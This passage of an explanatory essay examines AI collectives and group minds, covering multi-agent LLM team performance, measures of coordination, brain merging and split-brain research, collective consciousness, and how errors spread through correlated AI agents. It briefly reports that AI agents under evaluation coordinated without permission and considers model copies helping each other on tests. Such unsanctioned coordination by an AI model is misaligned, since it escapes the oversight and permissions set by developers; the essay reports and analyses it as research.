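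Only some of these failures show a lack of coherence. A team that drifts from its task, or whose members work from different versions of the plan, has trouble keeping to one goal. But the team that wrote the chess program had a clear goal and didn't check whether it had met it. Clearer roles and better checking improved some of the systems, but those systems still failed often.

These records don't show whether one agent would have done better alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents work separately and their results are then combined. In the second, a central agent hands out the work. In the third, the agents discuss the work as equals, and the fourth mixes central control with discussion. The researchers tested 180 combinations of team, model and task, and gave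 each the same tools and a similar limit on how much text it could read and write.

The best structure depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can look into revenue, costs and market trends separately, central control raised performance by about 81% over a single agent. In web search, discussion among equals raised it by about 9%. In a planning task in the game *Minecraft*, where each step changes the materials left for the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

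A likely reason is that messages use up part of the budget. When the work divides easily, the agents need few messages and gain from working in parallel. When every step depends on the last, each agent has to learn what the others have just done, which leaves less of the budget for thinking about the next move. This result fits Sandberg's expectation that borganisms would need different links for divisible and indivisible problems. The teams also differed in how far one agent's mistake spread.

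Kim and colleagues found that once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task, adding others usually brought little benefit or did harm. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the exact figures for teams and Cemri and colleagues' failure rates are probably out of date. A stronger model may do alone what used to take a team, but it may also keep better track of what its teammates are doing. None of these tests measures whether a team's preferences are consistent. Researchers could easily adapt a decoy test to measure this by giving a team and a single agent the same two options, then adding a worse third one and seeing whose choices change.

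### Telling coordination from coincidence

Agents can act in step without coordinating. Suppose three agents each name a number, and the numbers have to add up to 60. They can't talk, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all three say 25, the total is 75, which is too high, so they all drop to 15. The total is then 45, which is too low, so they all return to 25. Their guesses move together only because they all respond to the same signal in the same way. They could reach 60 by responding differently from one another, for example by settling on 25, 20 and 15.

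Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses a guessing game of this kind to look for real coordination. One of his measures compares how well the whole group's state predicts its future with how well the separate agents predict it:

Ψ = I(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ I(*X*ᵢ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

*V*ₜ is a measure of the whole group in round *t*, such as how far the total is from the target, and *X*ᵢ,ₜ is what agent *i* does in that round. I(*A*; *B*) is the amount of information that *A* gives about *B*. If Ψ is above zero, the group's state contains information about its future that we couldn't get by adding up the information from each agent. If Ψ is below zero, the result is inconclusive, because agents that behave alike provide the same information and the sum counts it several times. Riedl also compares the real games with scrambled versions of the data to see which patterns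 could arise by chance.

He gave the agents different instructions in different games. With only the basic instructions, the groups showed some joint structure over time, but the agents didn't divide the work usefully. When each agent had a different personality, they settled into distinct, stable patterns of guessing. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their guesses began to complement one another and serve the common target.

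So a short instruction can turn a set of similar agents into something more like a team. This is evidence of coordination, but not of a goal that belongs to the group, because Riedl gave every agent the target. To test whether the group behaves as one agent, he could change the target or the payoffs and see whether the group responds as a single player controlling all the numbers would.

Coordination can also arise when nobody wants it. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that many OpenAI agents being tested had coordinated without permission that July. Developers therefore can't assume that agents will act separately unless they are assigned a joint task.

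The agents' cooperation is much weaker evidence of a shared goal. Copies of one model that face the same test are likely to have the same individual goal anyway, and to identify the same advantage in helping each other. Ludwig could describe them as many agents of one event, like the people who break down a bakery door together. The case for a group goal would be stronger if the agents kept pursuing the same aim after researchers replaced some of them or changed what individual agents stood to gain, and if the remaining agents took over the work of those that had gone. If the cooperation ended as soon as it stopped helping each agent with its own test, the agents' separate goals would be enough to explain it.

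## Whether a collective is one mind or many

Suppose researchers found that a swarm of AI agents had a goal of its own. They would have reason to call the swarm one agent, but they still wouldn't know whether it had any experiences, or whether it would be the same swarm after engineers replaced half of it. People who ask whether a collective is one mind or many may mean any of these questions:

- How many agents are there?
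- How many streams of experience are there?
- What makes the collective the same one over time?

The number of minds in a collective can depend on whether we count agents or streams of experience. A shipping company with 500 employees may itself be an agent, which makes 501 agents. But if List is right that groups feel nothing, there are only 500 streams of experience. The company may also still exist in fifty years, when all 500 employees have left.

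The number of agents can also differ from the number of streams of experience within one human body. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, describes a person whose "day-self" wants to stay sober tonight and whose "night-self" will want to drink. This person presumably has one stream of experience at any moment, but Sebo thinks we can usefully treat the two selves as separate agents who owe each other a compromise.

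### Joining two brains

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes how two people might become one mind. Engineers would connect the two people's brains with artificial links similar to those inside each brain. Eventually, each person could remember anything the other could consciously remember. Sotala and Valpola call this coalescence.

Minds can merge to different degrees. In a light merger, a teacher and a student exchange some information through a link but otherwise think separately. One person could also receive another's memories while keeping their own way of thinking. In a full merger, both memories and thought processes join. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist who merges with a physicist. Their subjects may be connected in a way that only someone who knew both in depth would notice. In conversation, neither would know which parts of their knowledge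 to explain to the other.

Sotala and Valpola guess that merging minds would need at least millions of connections. The corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. A 2006 experiment they cite, in which a person controlled a robotic hand by thought, used 96 electrodes.

They expect a direct link between brains to produce a mind with only one centre of attention. On the theory they use, each region of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) may have several possible interpretations of its input. Signals from other regions influence which one it settles on, so the regions tend to settle on the same object. Two brains with enough links would influence each other in the same way. Cutting the links might restore two minds, each without access to the other's knowledge, so they would have to transfer any knowledge they wanted to keep before the links were cut.

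Sotala and Valpola prefer an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex that the brain would gradually learn to use as part of itself. Two people could then connect their exocortices, which could keep several trains of thought from interfering with one another while a shared memory stored what was learned in each. The result would be several centres of attention with the same memories. If they also had the same goals, they might count as one agent with several streams of experience.

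Growing together would probably take months or years, because the brain and the device would have to learn to interpret each other's signals. Sotala and Valpola also assume that most of the cortex uses variations of one basic method, which an exocortex could copy. They admit that they skip over many practical details.

### Albert, Bob and Albob

Suppose that Albert and Bob merge completely. The resulting person, "Albob", remembers both of their childhoods. Has either man survived?

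Many philosophers think that a person survives as whoever is psychologically continuous with them, for example by inheriting their memories. On some versions of this theory, Albob is both Albert and Bob. Other versions also require the original thought processes to continue, which might not happen if a single centre of attention replaced two. On a stricter version, a person is identical to a past or future person only if they are continuous with nobody else at that time. Albob is continuous with two earlier people, so on this view he is someone new, and Albert and Bob no longer exist.

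Each answer has an awkward consequence. If Albert is Albob and Bob is Albob, then it seems to follow that Albert is Bob, although they could have played chess against each other before the merger. The stricter theory avoids this, but it makes Albert's survival depend on what happens to Bob. On that theory, Albert would have survived being linked to a blank exocortex but does not survive being linked to Bob, even though exactly the same memories are preserved in both cases.

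Sotala and Valpola don't choose between the theories, but they point out that Albob may well feel like both men whichever is right. That feeling can't settle the question, since he would have the same memories either way. It might still affect how he behaves, because someone who remembers being several people may care less about preserving any one of them.

### What happens when surgeons divide a brain

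Sotala and Valpola compare coalescence to a split-brain operation in reverse, and Sandberg also uses the brain's hemispheres as a model for borganisms. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, which connects the two hemispheres. If this operation splits one mind into two, building a similar connection between two brains might merge their minds.

The usual evidence for two minds comes from showing each hemisphere something different. The left hemisphere processes the right side of the visual field, controls the right hand and usually produces speech. The right hemisphere processes the left side and controls the left hand. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who is shown "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand,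 and neither hemisphere combines the words into "hot dog".

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, challenged this picture. They tested two patients extensively and confirmed that they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides of the visual field. But the patients could report that something had appeared on either side, whether they answered with either hand or in words. Pinto and colleagues concluded that perception was divided but consciousness was not. The review *Split-Brain* suggests that when earlier patients said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify or name what was there.

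Another possible explanation is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up clues from what the other makes the body do. For example, if the right hemisphere sees a flash and turns the head slightly, the left hemisphere can feel the movement and say "left". The patients' brains may also have changed since surgery. Discover Magazine reports that both had their operations decades earlier, and that Pinto and colleagues themselves suggested the hemispheres might have found new ways to share information.

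Bekir and colleagues tested patients with more recent operations. Three had a completely cut corpus callosum, and a fourth, BT, still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one task, a researcher touched one of the blindfolded patient's fingers, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the other. In another, patients named objects by touch.

| Patient | Located touch on the same hand | Located touch on the other hand | Named objects in the right hand | Named objects in the left hand |
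|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT (1 cm left) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| NR (fully cut) | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ (fully cut) | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ (fully cut) | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

TJ's results are the most striking. She insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand when asked to name an object in it, but she could accurately locate touches on that hand when she didn't have to speak. Some of the other results come from too few trials to show much. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which the researchers counted as no better than chance, although it narrowly missed their cutoff.

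The researchers had expected BT's remaining fibres to carry only visual information, but he showed no sign of division in any task. Brain scans support this result. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that patients with a partial cut kept widespread coordination between the hemispheres, and only those with a complete cut lost most of it.

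The dispute about complete cuts continues. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's March 2026 symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, Michael Miller, one of Bekir's co-authors, reported that some of the new patients had taken a version of Pinto's test with eye tracking and had shown no sign of unified control. Edward de Haan, who worked with Pinto, still argued for one conscious agent. He said that patients' answers didn't depend on which hand they used, even when they were highly confident of having seen something.

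BT's case makes coalescence look somewhat easier. Sandberg based his guess about the bandwidth of a shared mind on the whole corpus callosum, and BT manages with a small part of it. But BT's hemispheres had developed together, unlike two adult brains, and he had about six years to adapt after surgery. Earlier patients with a similar remnant, tested within six months of surgery, still had some difficulties.

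These experiments also measure which information the hemispheres share and what they can control. The results are good evidence about how many agents there are, but weaker evidence about how many streams of experience there are, because two streams with the same contents might produce the same answers as one.

### The argument that the United States is conscious

If a mind can be spread over two linked brains, it might also be spread over millions of people. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues roughly as follows:

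1. Materialism is true, so beings are conscious because of how their matter is organised.
2. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require great intelligence.
3. Aliens that behaved much like us would be conscious even if their bodies worked very differently.
4. Such aliens could have bodies in separate pieces, or consist of many smaller creatures, so neither feature rules out consciousness.
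5. The United States has the kinds of organisation that materialists usually think make brains conscious, and has them at least as much as a rabbit does.
6. So the United States is probably conscious.

He supports the fourth premise with two imaginary species. "Supersquids" think with nerve centres in a thousand tentacles, which can detach and swim away while still exchanging light signals. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but ten million insects inside them do the work of neurons. Antheads join human companies and appreciate Shakespeare, although no single insect knows who he was. If we met these aliens, we would probably think they were conscious.

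For the fifth premise, Schwitzgebel compares the amount of information that passes between neurons with the amount that passes between Americans. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one part in 300 of what these cells detect counts as information from other people, the total is

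3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴.

This is a generous comparison, since a cell in the eye that responds to a billboard does something very different from a link between neurons. Schwitzgebel accepts that quantity isn't enough, because a huge computer download wouldn't be conscious. He adds that the country pursues goals, responds to threats, counts its own population and states its position to other countries.

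Some philosophers reject the fourth premise because they think a conscious being can't be made of other conscious beings. Hilary Putnam simply made this a rule, to avoid saying that a swarm of bees could feel pain as a single creature. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, whose integrated information theory links consciousness to how much information a system integrates, has a similar rule that when one such system contains another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious.

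These rules have strange results of their own. The philosopher Ned Block imagines tiny conscious organisms that enter someone's brain and take over the work of its neurons. Under Putnam's rule, the person would no longer be conscious, even though they would talk and act just as before. Schwitzgebel argues that on Tononi's theory, a large and complicated enough election could integrate more information than any voter's brain. One extra ballot could push the election past that threshold and make every voter lose consciousness, without changing anyone's behavior.

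Other critics look for something that brains have and countries lack. Andy Clark has argued that consciousness requires fast, closely synchronised activity. Schwitzgebel replies that we wouldn't deny consciousness to intelligent aliens because their thoughts took hours to cross their enormous bodies. David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, that a country's abilities may come mostly from the abilities of its citizens, and only slightly from how they interact. Schwitzgebel answers that parts of a rabbit's brain also do much of their work separately, such as spotting a snake, and then pass on the result. Chalmers's suggestion still identifies a real difference between countries and brains, because a citizen alone on a desert island can think perfectly well, while a piece of a rabbit's brain probably can't do much by itself. But nobody has turned this difference into a precise rule.

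A materialist can also deny the third premise and say that only neurons, or something very like them, can produce experience. Block and the philosopher John Searle hold views of this kind. They have to explain what is special about neurons, and Schwitzgebel thinks the best available explanations cite features that the United States also has.

He isn't sure whether he has given a reason to believe that the country is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find a better theory, or a reason to distrust general theories of consciousness. The argument also leaves open whether the country would have coherent goals, since a conscious country could want contradictory things.

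### Between one mind and two

If the United States is conscious, there may be many more minds to count. Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* asks whether each state, city and household would be conscious too, and whether China without one of its citizens would be a mind in addition to China.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole* that the number of conscious subjects may not be a whole number. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that someone has together. For example, a man is one subject if he tastes a cake, feels warm tea in his mouth and remembers his childhood, all as parts of one experience.

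They discuss a case from the philosopher Luke Roelofs, in which someone joins two conscious brains one nerve connection at a time until they form a single subject. There are four possibilities:

- The number of subjects stays the same throughout.
- There were never any subjects.
- One particular connection suddenly turns two subjects into one.
- The change is gradual, so at some stages there are neither clearly two subjects nor clearly one.

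Schwitzgebel and Nelson favour a gradual change, because it would be odd for one tiny connection to make such a large difference. They describe two aliens who each have a million experiences of their own and share just one, the faint sound of a distant motor. These aliens are plausibly two subjects. If they instead share a million experiences and differ only in that one sees a green dot and the other a red one, they are plausibly one subject with a slight division. As their brains slowly fuse, they could pass from the first situation to the second, and somewhere in the middle neither description would fit.

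Roelofs accepts that there is no exact moment when two intelligent subjects become one, but says the number of conscious subjects never changes. On his view, every collection of things is already conscious in some way. Albert's and Bob's brains therefore make up a subject even before anyone connects them, and the links make that subject more unified and intelligent. This avoids a sudden jump, but it means Albert's left shoe and the Moon together form a conscious subject.

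Integrated information theory, by contrast, implies a sharp change from one mind to two. At the 2026 symposium, the neuroscientist Christof Koch said that as a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, there should be a point where severing a few more fibres splits one mind into two. He thinks that BT's case supports this. But BT and the patients with complete cuts differ greatly in how many fibres remain, so the change between them could also be gradual. Bekir and colleagues suggest a threshold for how well the hemispheres can reorganise, which needn't be a threshold for the number of minds.

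It is hard to imagine having experiences that are only partly unified. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that we should expect this difficulty, because when we try, we combine the experiences in our own unified imagination and so imagine a unified mind.

The Hogan twins may be a real example of minds that partly overlap. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains. According to Sebo, they report that they can see through each other's eyes and think each other's thoughts. Each can control a different combination of their arms and legs, and they have different personalities. They are clearly two people in many ways, but it is less clear that each of their experiences belongs to only one of them.

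The number of minds in an AI system could be even harder to determine. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine a system in orbit that is linked to 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processor. This might be one subject with many bodies if the links are dense, or 201 subjects if they are sparse. A system halfway between these would not resemble a crowd of 101 people, so it would be misleading to say that it has 101 subjects.

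### Who keeps the promises?

A collective has to decide what it wants before philosophers settle these questions. Sotala and Valpola think that two minds with the same goal might merge so that neither could leave the work to the other or break their agreement. Minds with different goals might merge as a kind of trade, with the new mind pursuing both goals. Sotala and Valpola suggest that a mind devoted to Finland's economic interests could easily merge with one devoted to Sweden's, but would have to think harder about merging with one devoted to Uganda's.

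Merging can also reveal disagreements. In one example, two minds merge because both want to promote communism. After studying it further, they discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, or one decides that communism doesn't work while the other still believes in it. They may then want to separate.

Shared memories would resolve only some of these disputes. They could help if the two minds disagreed because they had read different books, since each would now remember both sets. But if they wanted different kinds of society, they would only understand their disagreement better. With two centres of attention, the Leninist and the Maoist could bargain or part ways, but with only one, they might become a single mind with conflicting wishes, like a person who can't decide. Sotala and Valpola say that deeper integration may reduce such conflicts, but they don't know whether deeply merged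 minds could still separate safely.

Separation raises the question of who must keep promises made before the split. Suppose Albob borrows £10,000 and then splits into two people who both remember signing the contract. On the stricter theory of identity, neither is Albob, so it might seem that nobody owes the money and that splitting is an easy way to escape debt. If both are Albob, the lender might demand the full amount from each. Sotala and Valpola raise this problem but don't solve it. The simplest solution is probably to specify in the contract who will pay after a split.

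Sebo makes a similar point about responsibility. A new president may have a duty to apologise for what a previous one did, even though they are different people, because both represent the same nation. Similarly, a company still has to repay a loan after everyone who negotiated it has left. But when a collective splits, both halves may have its records, habits and former members. Continuity alone can't show which half should honour the original collective's treaties, so the halves must agree on this or have an outside authority decide.

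Changes in a collective's membership can change its goal, even if everyone agrees that it is still the same collective. If Amy copies herself and her firm counts the copy as another partner, her tastes get double weight, which is enough to move the firm from York to Leeds. Two new partners who shared Ben's tastes would move it to Hull instead. The firm could prevent the first change by having Amy and all her copies split one partner's weight. It would then have to decide what to do once the copies had lived apart long enough to want different things.

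Copying could also affect which goals survive. Sotala and Valpola imagine a future in which people's minds run as software and employers pay to copy the best workers. Copies of a worker who was only 0.1% better than the next best, and didn't mind being copied, might end up doing nearly every job in a profession. Minds that cared little about their own identity could gain an advantage by copying themselves and merging freely, and eventually become the majority. In the most extreme case, collectives would trade or steal memories until they all knew nearly the same things and differed only in their ultimate goals. Sotala and Valpola suggest that it might then make more sense to track the goals than the minds that held them. This could happen only if memories could move between minds without bringing their owners' goals along, and nobody knows whether they could.

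## How errors and harmful ideas spread through a collective

If memories can pass from one mind to another, so can mistakes. Sandberg counts "memetic infection" among the most worrying weaknesses of a borganism. A meme is an idea that is copied from mind to mind, like a rumour or a slogan. Memes spread easily where communication is intense, so the dense links that let a borganism think together would also carry a harmful idea to all its units very quickly.

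Some harmful ideas would come from outside, for example brought by a unit that joined unwillingly. Sandberg suggests that two borganisms in contact could use some of their units as a firewall. But a firewall can't stop ideas that start inside, and he expects a borganism to produce some harmful ones by accident during ordinary thinking. Suppose one unit proposes that the borganism stop reconsidering settled plans to save time. The others find this sensible and pass it on. Once most of them believe it, the rule becomes a settled plan too, and nobody reconsiders it.

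### When an idea takes off

Suppose that a unit with a false idea has a 5% chance of passing it along each of its links before something corrects it. The average number of new carriers per carrier is then

*R* = 0.05 × number of links.

With 10 links per unit, *R* is 0.5. A hundred carriers produce 50 more, those produce 25, and the idea dies out. With 100 links, *R* is 5, and a single carrier leads to 5 more, then 25, then 125, then 625. The idea and each unit's resistance to it are the same in both cases. The threshold is 20 links, where *R* is 1 and each carrier produces one more.

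*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a more detailed model of this kind to teams of AI agents. An error starts to grow if the rate at which agents pass it on, multiplied by a measure of how well connected they are, is higher than the rate at which they recover from it. The model's curves closely matched the spread of errors in several topologies. However, the researchers chose the rates to fit each set of results, which is easier than predicting the results in advance.

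The simple model leaves out several things:

- **Hubs.** If most units have 10 links but one is linked to 1,000 others, an idea that reaches that one will pass to about 50 more at once.
- **Limited numbers.** A collective of 1,000 units soon runs out of units that haven't heard the idea, and many links lead back to existing carriers.
- **Repetition.** If ten neighbours each have a separate 5% chance of convincing a unit, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. It may be higher in practice, because, as *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out, a claim can gain credibility each time an agent meets it again.
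- **Shared causes.** *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that AI agents with the same instructions or the same underlying model may fail together. An observer could mistake this for contagion.

The model also assumes that an idea stays the same as it spreads. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI agents in *Mind Viruses*. In one experiment, agents met in pairs and afterwards remembered only what they had written in their files. Ideas could survive a chain of ten meetings, but they often changed. One message about the rights of AI systems lost its claims about rights, and one about American dominance turned into a message about the agents' computing platform. In some chains, the idea kept spreading just as well after most of its original content had gone.

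This partly supports Sandberg's expectation that a collective will produce self-spreading ideas, since nobody designed the later versions. But retelling often made the ideas more palatable to the agents. Harmful ideas also spread less well than harmless ones, and some models rejected the most harmful ones completely. The researchers chose the starting ideas for their ability to spread, so the experiments can't show how often such ideas would arise naturally. They describe the risk as "real but currently limited".

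An ordinary mistake can spread even when it contains no instruction to repeat it. Xie and colleagues describe how agents start their work from one another's output. After several agents have built on a small inaccuracy, it looks like something the team has established.

### Why numbers protect only against independent errors

A collective that decides by majority vote gives a wrong answer only if most of its units are wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem shows when this makes large groups reliable. If voters choose between two answers, each is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, then a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

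For three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

With 101 voters, the figure is about 98%. The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

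Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a closely linked collective. Let *r* be the correlation between two units' errors, which is 0 if one unit's mistakes tell us nothing about another's and 1 if they always make mistakes together. The average of *n* votes then varies as much as the average of

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. However large *n* becomes, *m* never exceeds 1/*r*.

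| Correlation between errors | 9 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

*Odds Law* (2026) points out that if the correlation between units' errors is only 0.1, a thousand units are worth about ten independent ones. The last 900 add the equivalent of less than one independent vote. If each unit is right 60% of the time, an approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) implies that a majority vote of all 1,000 would be right about 74% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong.

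The effective number of votes is a useful warning, but it doesn't determine the group's accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cautions that the ceiling assumes a single common correlation and may not hold for more complicated patterns. Accuracy also depends on why the units make mistakes together. Suppose a tenth of all questions are misleading, and each unit is right 65% of the time on ordinary questions and 15% of the time on misleading ones, or 60% overall. The correlation is about 0.09, so the approximation gives the majority an accuracy of about 75%. But a very large collective would actually get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, for an accuracy of about 90%, and adding more units wouldn't help with the remaining 10%.

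### What happens when people see each other's answers

People who start with independent opinions can lose that independence by communicating. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students into 12 groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw either everyone's estimates, only the group's average, or nothing. The researchers paid them for accuracy, not for agreeing.

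When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true answer tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and sometimes outside it.

A simple identity helps explain this result:

group's error = average individual error − diversity.

The errors here are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance from the group's mean. For the first section's three guesses of an ox's weight, the average individual error is about 1,242 and the diversity is about 1,217, so the group error is 25. When members of a group copy one another, their diversity falls. If their average individual error falls by the same amount, the members do better on average but the group does no better. This is roughly what happened to the students.

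The experiment showed that social influence made groups overconfident, but it did not show that their combined estimates got worse. The students could exchange only numbers, and the damage was smaller on easier questions. Later studies found different effects on accuracy. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, several found that exchanging estimates helped, and the result depends partly on how the first estimates are distributed.

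Sandberg also expects borganisms to suffer from groupthink, in which a group's consensus cuts it off from reality and it stops questioning its assumptions. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term in the 1970s and used it to explain disasters such as the escalation of the Vietnam War. The evidence for the theory is weak. Esser (1998), in *Groupthink*, counts hundreds of publications that cite it but only tens of empirical studies, and reports an earlier review in which most studies gave it only partial support. Aldag and Fuller object that the theory generalises widely from a small and restricted sample, and Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) call the evidence "at best, mixed". If researchers look mainly at famous failures, they may also miss groups that were just as eager to agree but made good decisions.

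A borganism could have a similar problem even if the theory of groupthink is wrong. The students in Lorenz and colleagues' study had no leader and were under no pressure to be loyal, but their estimates still converged.

### The mistakes that AI models share

AI models can make the same mistakes without communicating. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 language models. In one set of multiple-choice results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

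*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a panel of models. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

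Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, so models marked wrong on ambiguous sentences may simply have read the question differently. But the panel of models was equivalent to only about two independent votes on another task, where the correct answers were less open to dispute. By a rough estimate, panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which is more than the models but still far from ten.

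Other studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5% alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often rejected a correct answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecast errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

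Several of these models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But if more accurate models also share more of their mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found, a panel's errors may become rarer and still be hard for its members to detect.

### Would it help to share reasons?

Sandberg thinks that a borganism with enough bandwidth may suffer less from groupthink than people do. Its units could share their reasoning as well as their conclusions. Other units could then treat each view as a model to analyse, test or combine with their own, instead of as a bare assertion.

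In the broken machine example from the section on combining beliefs, the two engineers confirm each other's mistake about the valve if they share only their conclusions, but find the fault if they also share their reasons.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing Sandberg's claim. Five copies of a language model answered 4,900 questions separately. Where they disagreed, each copy reconsidered under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasons.

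| What the copies saw | Individual accuracy where they had disagreed | Majority's accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Answers | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Answers and reasons | 45.9% | 77.35% |

Sharing reasons made individual copies slightly more accurate, but the majority answer was no more accurate than when the copies thought again alone. Compared with thinking alone, sharing reasons corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. Hao and colleagues looked at 487 cases in which a copy changed its answer only after it saw reasons. In 146 of these it corrected a mistake, in 166 it abandoned a right answer, and in the rest it swapped one wrong answer for another.

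This is evidence against the idea that sharing reasons always helps, but it isn't a fair test of a borganism. The copies had the same training and saw the same question, so they had little to teach one another, unlike the engineers. They are also likely to find the same bad arguments convincing. In Kohli's study, asking models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Sandberg also wants the units to share the process that produces an answer, and a written explanation may leave out much of that process.

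A better experiment would give each unit different evidence, some of it false, and compare groups that share nothing, groups that share only conclusions, and groups that share both conclusions and reasons. Researchers would run it with people and with AI agents, using both similar and varied units. They would have to score whether the group's final answer is correct, because a group can agree on a mistake. Cases in which a minority is right would be the most informative. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) suggests that debate succeeds when agents let a minority's reasoning overturn a wrong consensus. If sharing reasons works as Sandberg hopes, it should help correct minorities persuade the group more often than it helps wrong ones.

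### Defences and what they cost

The simplest way to protect dissent is to collect everyone's judgment before anyone sees the others'. This preserves diversity, but the members can't learn from one another until later. Sandberg recommends letting dissenting minorities present their views, and notes that a borganism that has to make its units conform tends to suppress such minorities.

Dissent is useful only if the group can tell good objections from bad ones. When Hao and colleagues weakened agents' influence on one another, this blocked corrections as well as mistakes, so accuracy didn't noticeably improve. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports more success with a method that adjusts to the state of the debate. On a set of school mathematics problems, agents in a correct minority gave in to a wrong majority 43% of the time in ordinary debate. The new method cut this to 12.5% and also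 made agents in a wrong minority more willing to accept a correct majority. The experiment used copies of one small model, so larger or more varied teams may behave differently.

A collective can also keep harmful ideas below the threshold by limiting its links, to fewer than 20 per unit in the simple model. But if true ideas, including corrections, also have a 5% chance of passing along each link, they die out too. Limiting links can separate true ideas from false ones only if true ideas are more likely to be passed on, as they may be when units check what they hear. Suppose that checking gives true ideas a 20% chance of passing along each link and leaves false ones at 5%. True ideas then spread and false ones die out if each unit has between 5 and 20 links. Sparse links may also leave pockets of error. *A normative theory of luck* describes crowds that are wise as a whole but foolish locally,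 because people mostly influence those near them.

Units could instead record where each claim came from. If ten units repeat a claim they all got from one source, the others can then count it once instead of ten times. Xie and colleagues built a system that tracks claims through a team of AI agents and steps in when it detects a likely error. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs, but tracing and checking messages took extra work. Tracking sources protects against repetition, but it doesn't help if ten units make the same mistake separately.

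To avoid shared errors, a collective needs units that think differently. If the errors of Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.20 instead of 0.39, the models would be worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Using models from different companies isn't enough. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the panel's value fell to 1.9 votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same questions. Units that think differently may also find it harder to understand one another.

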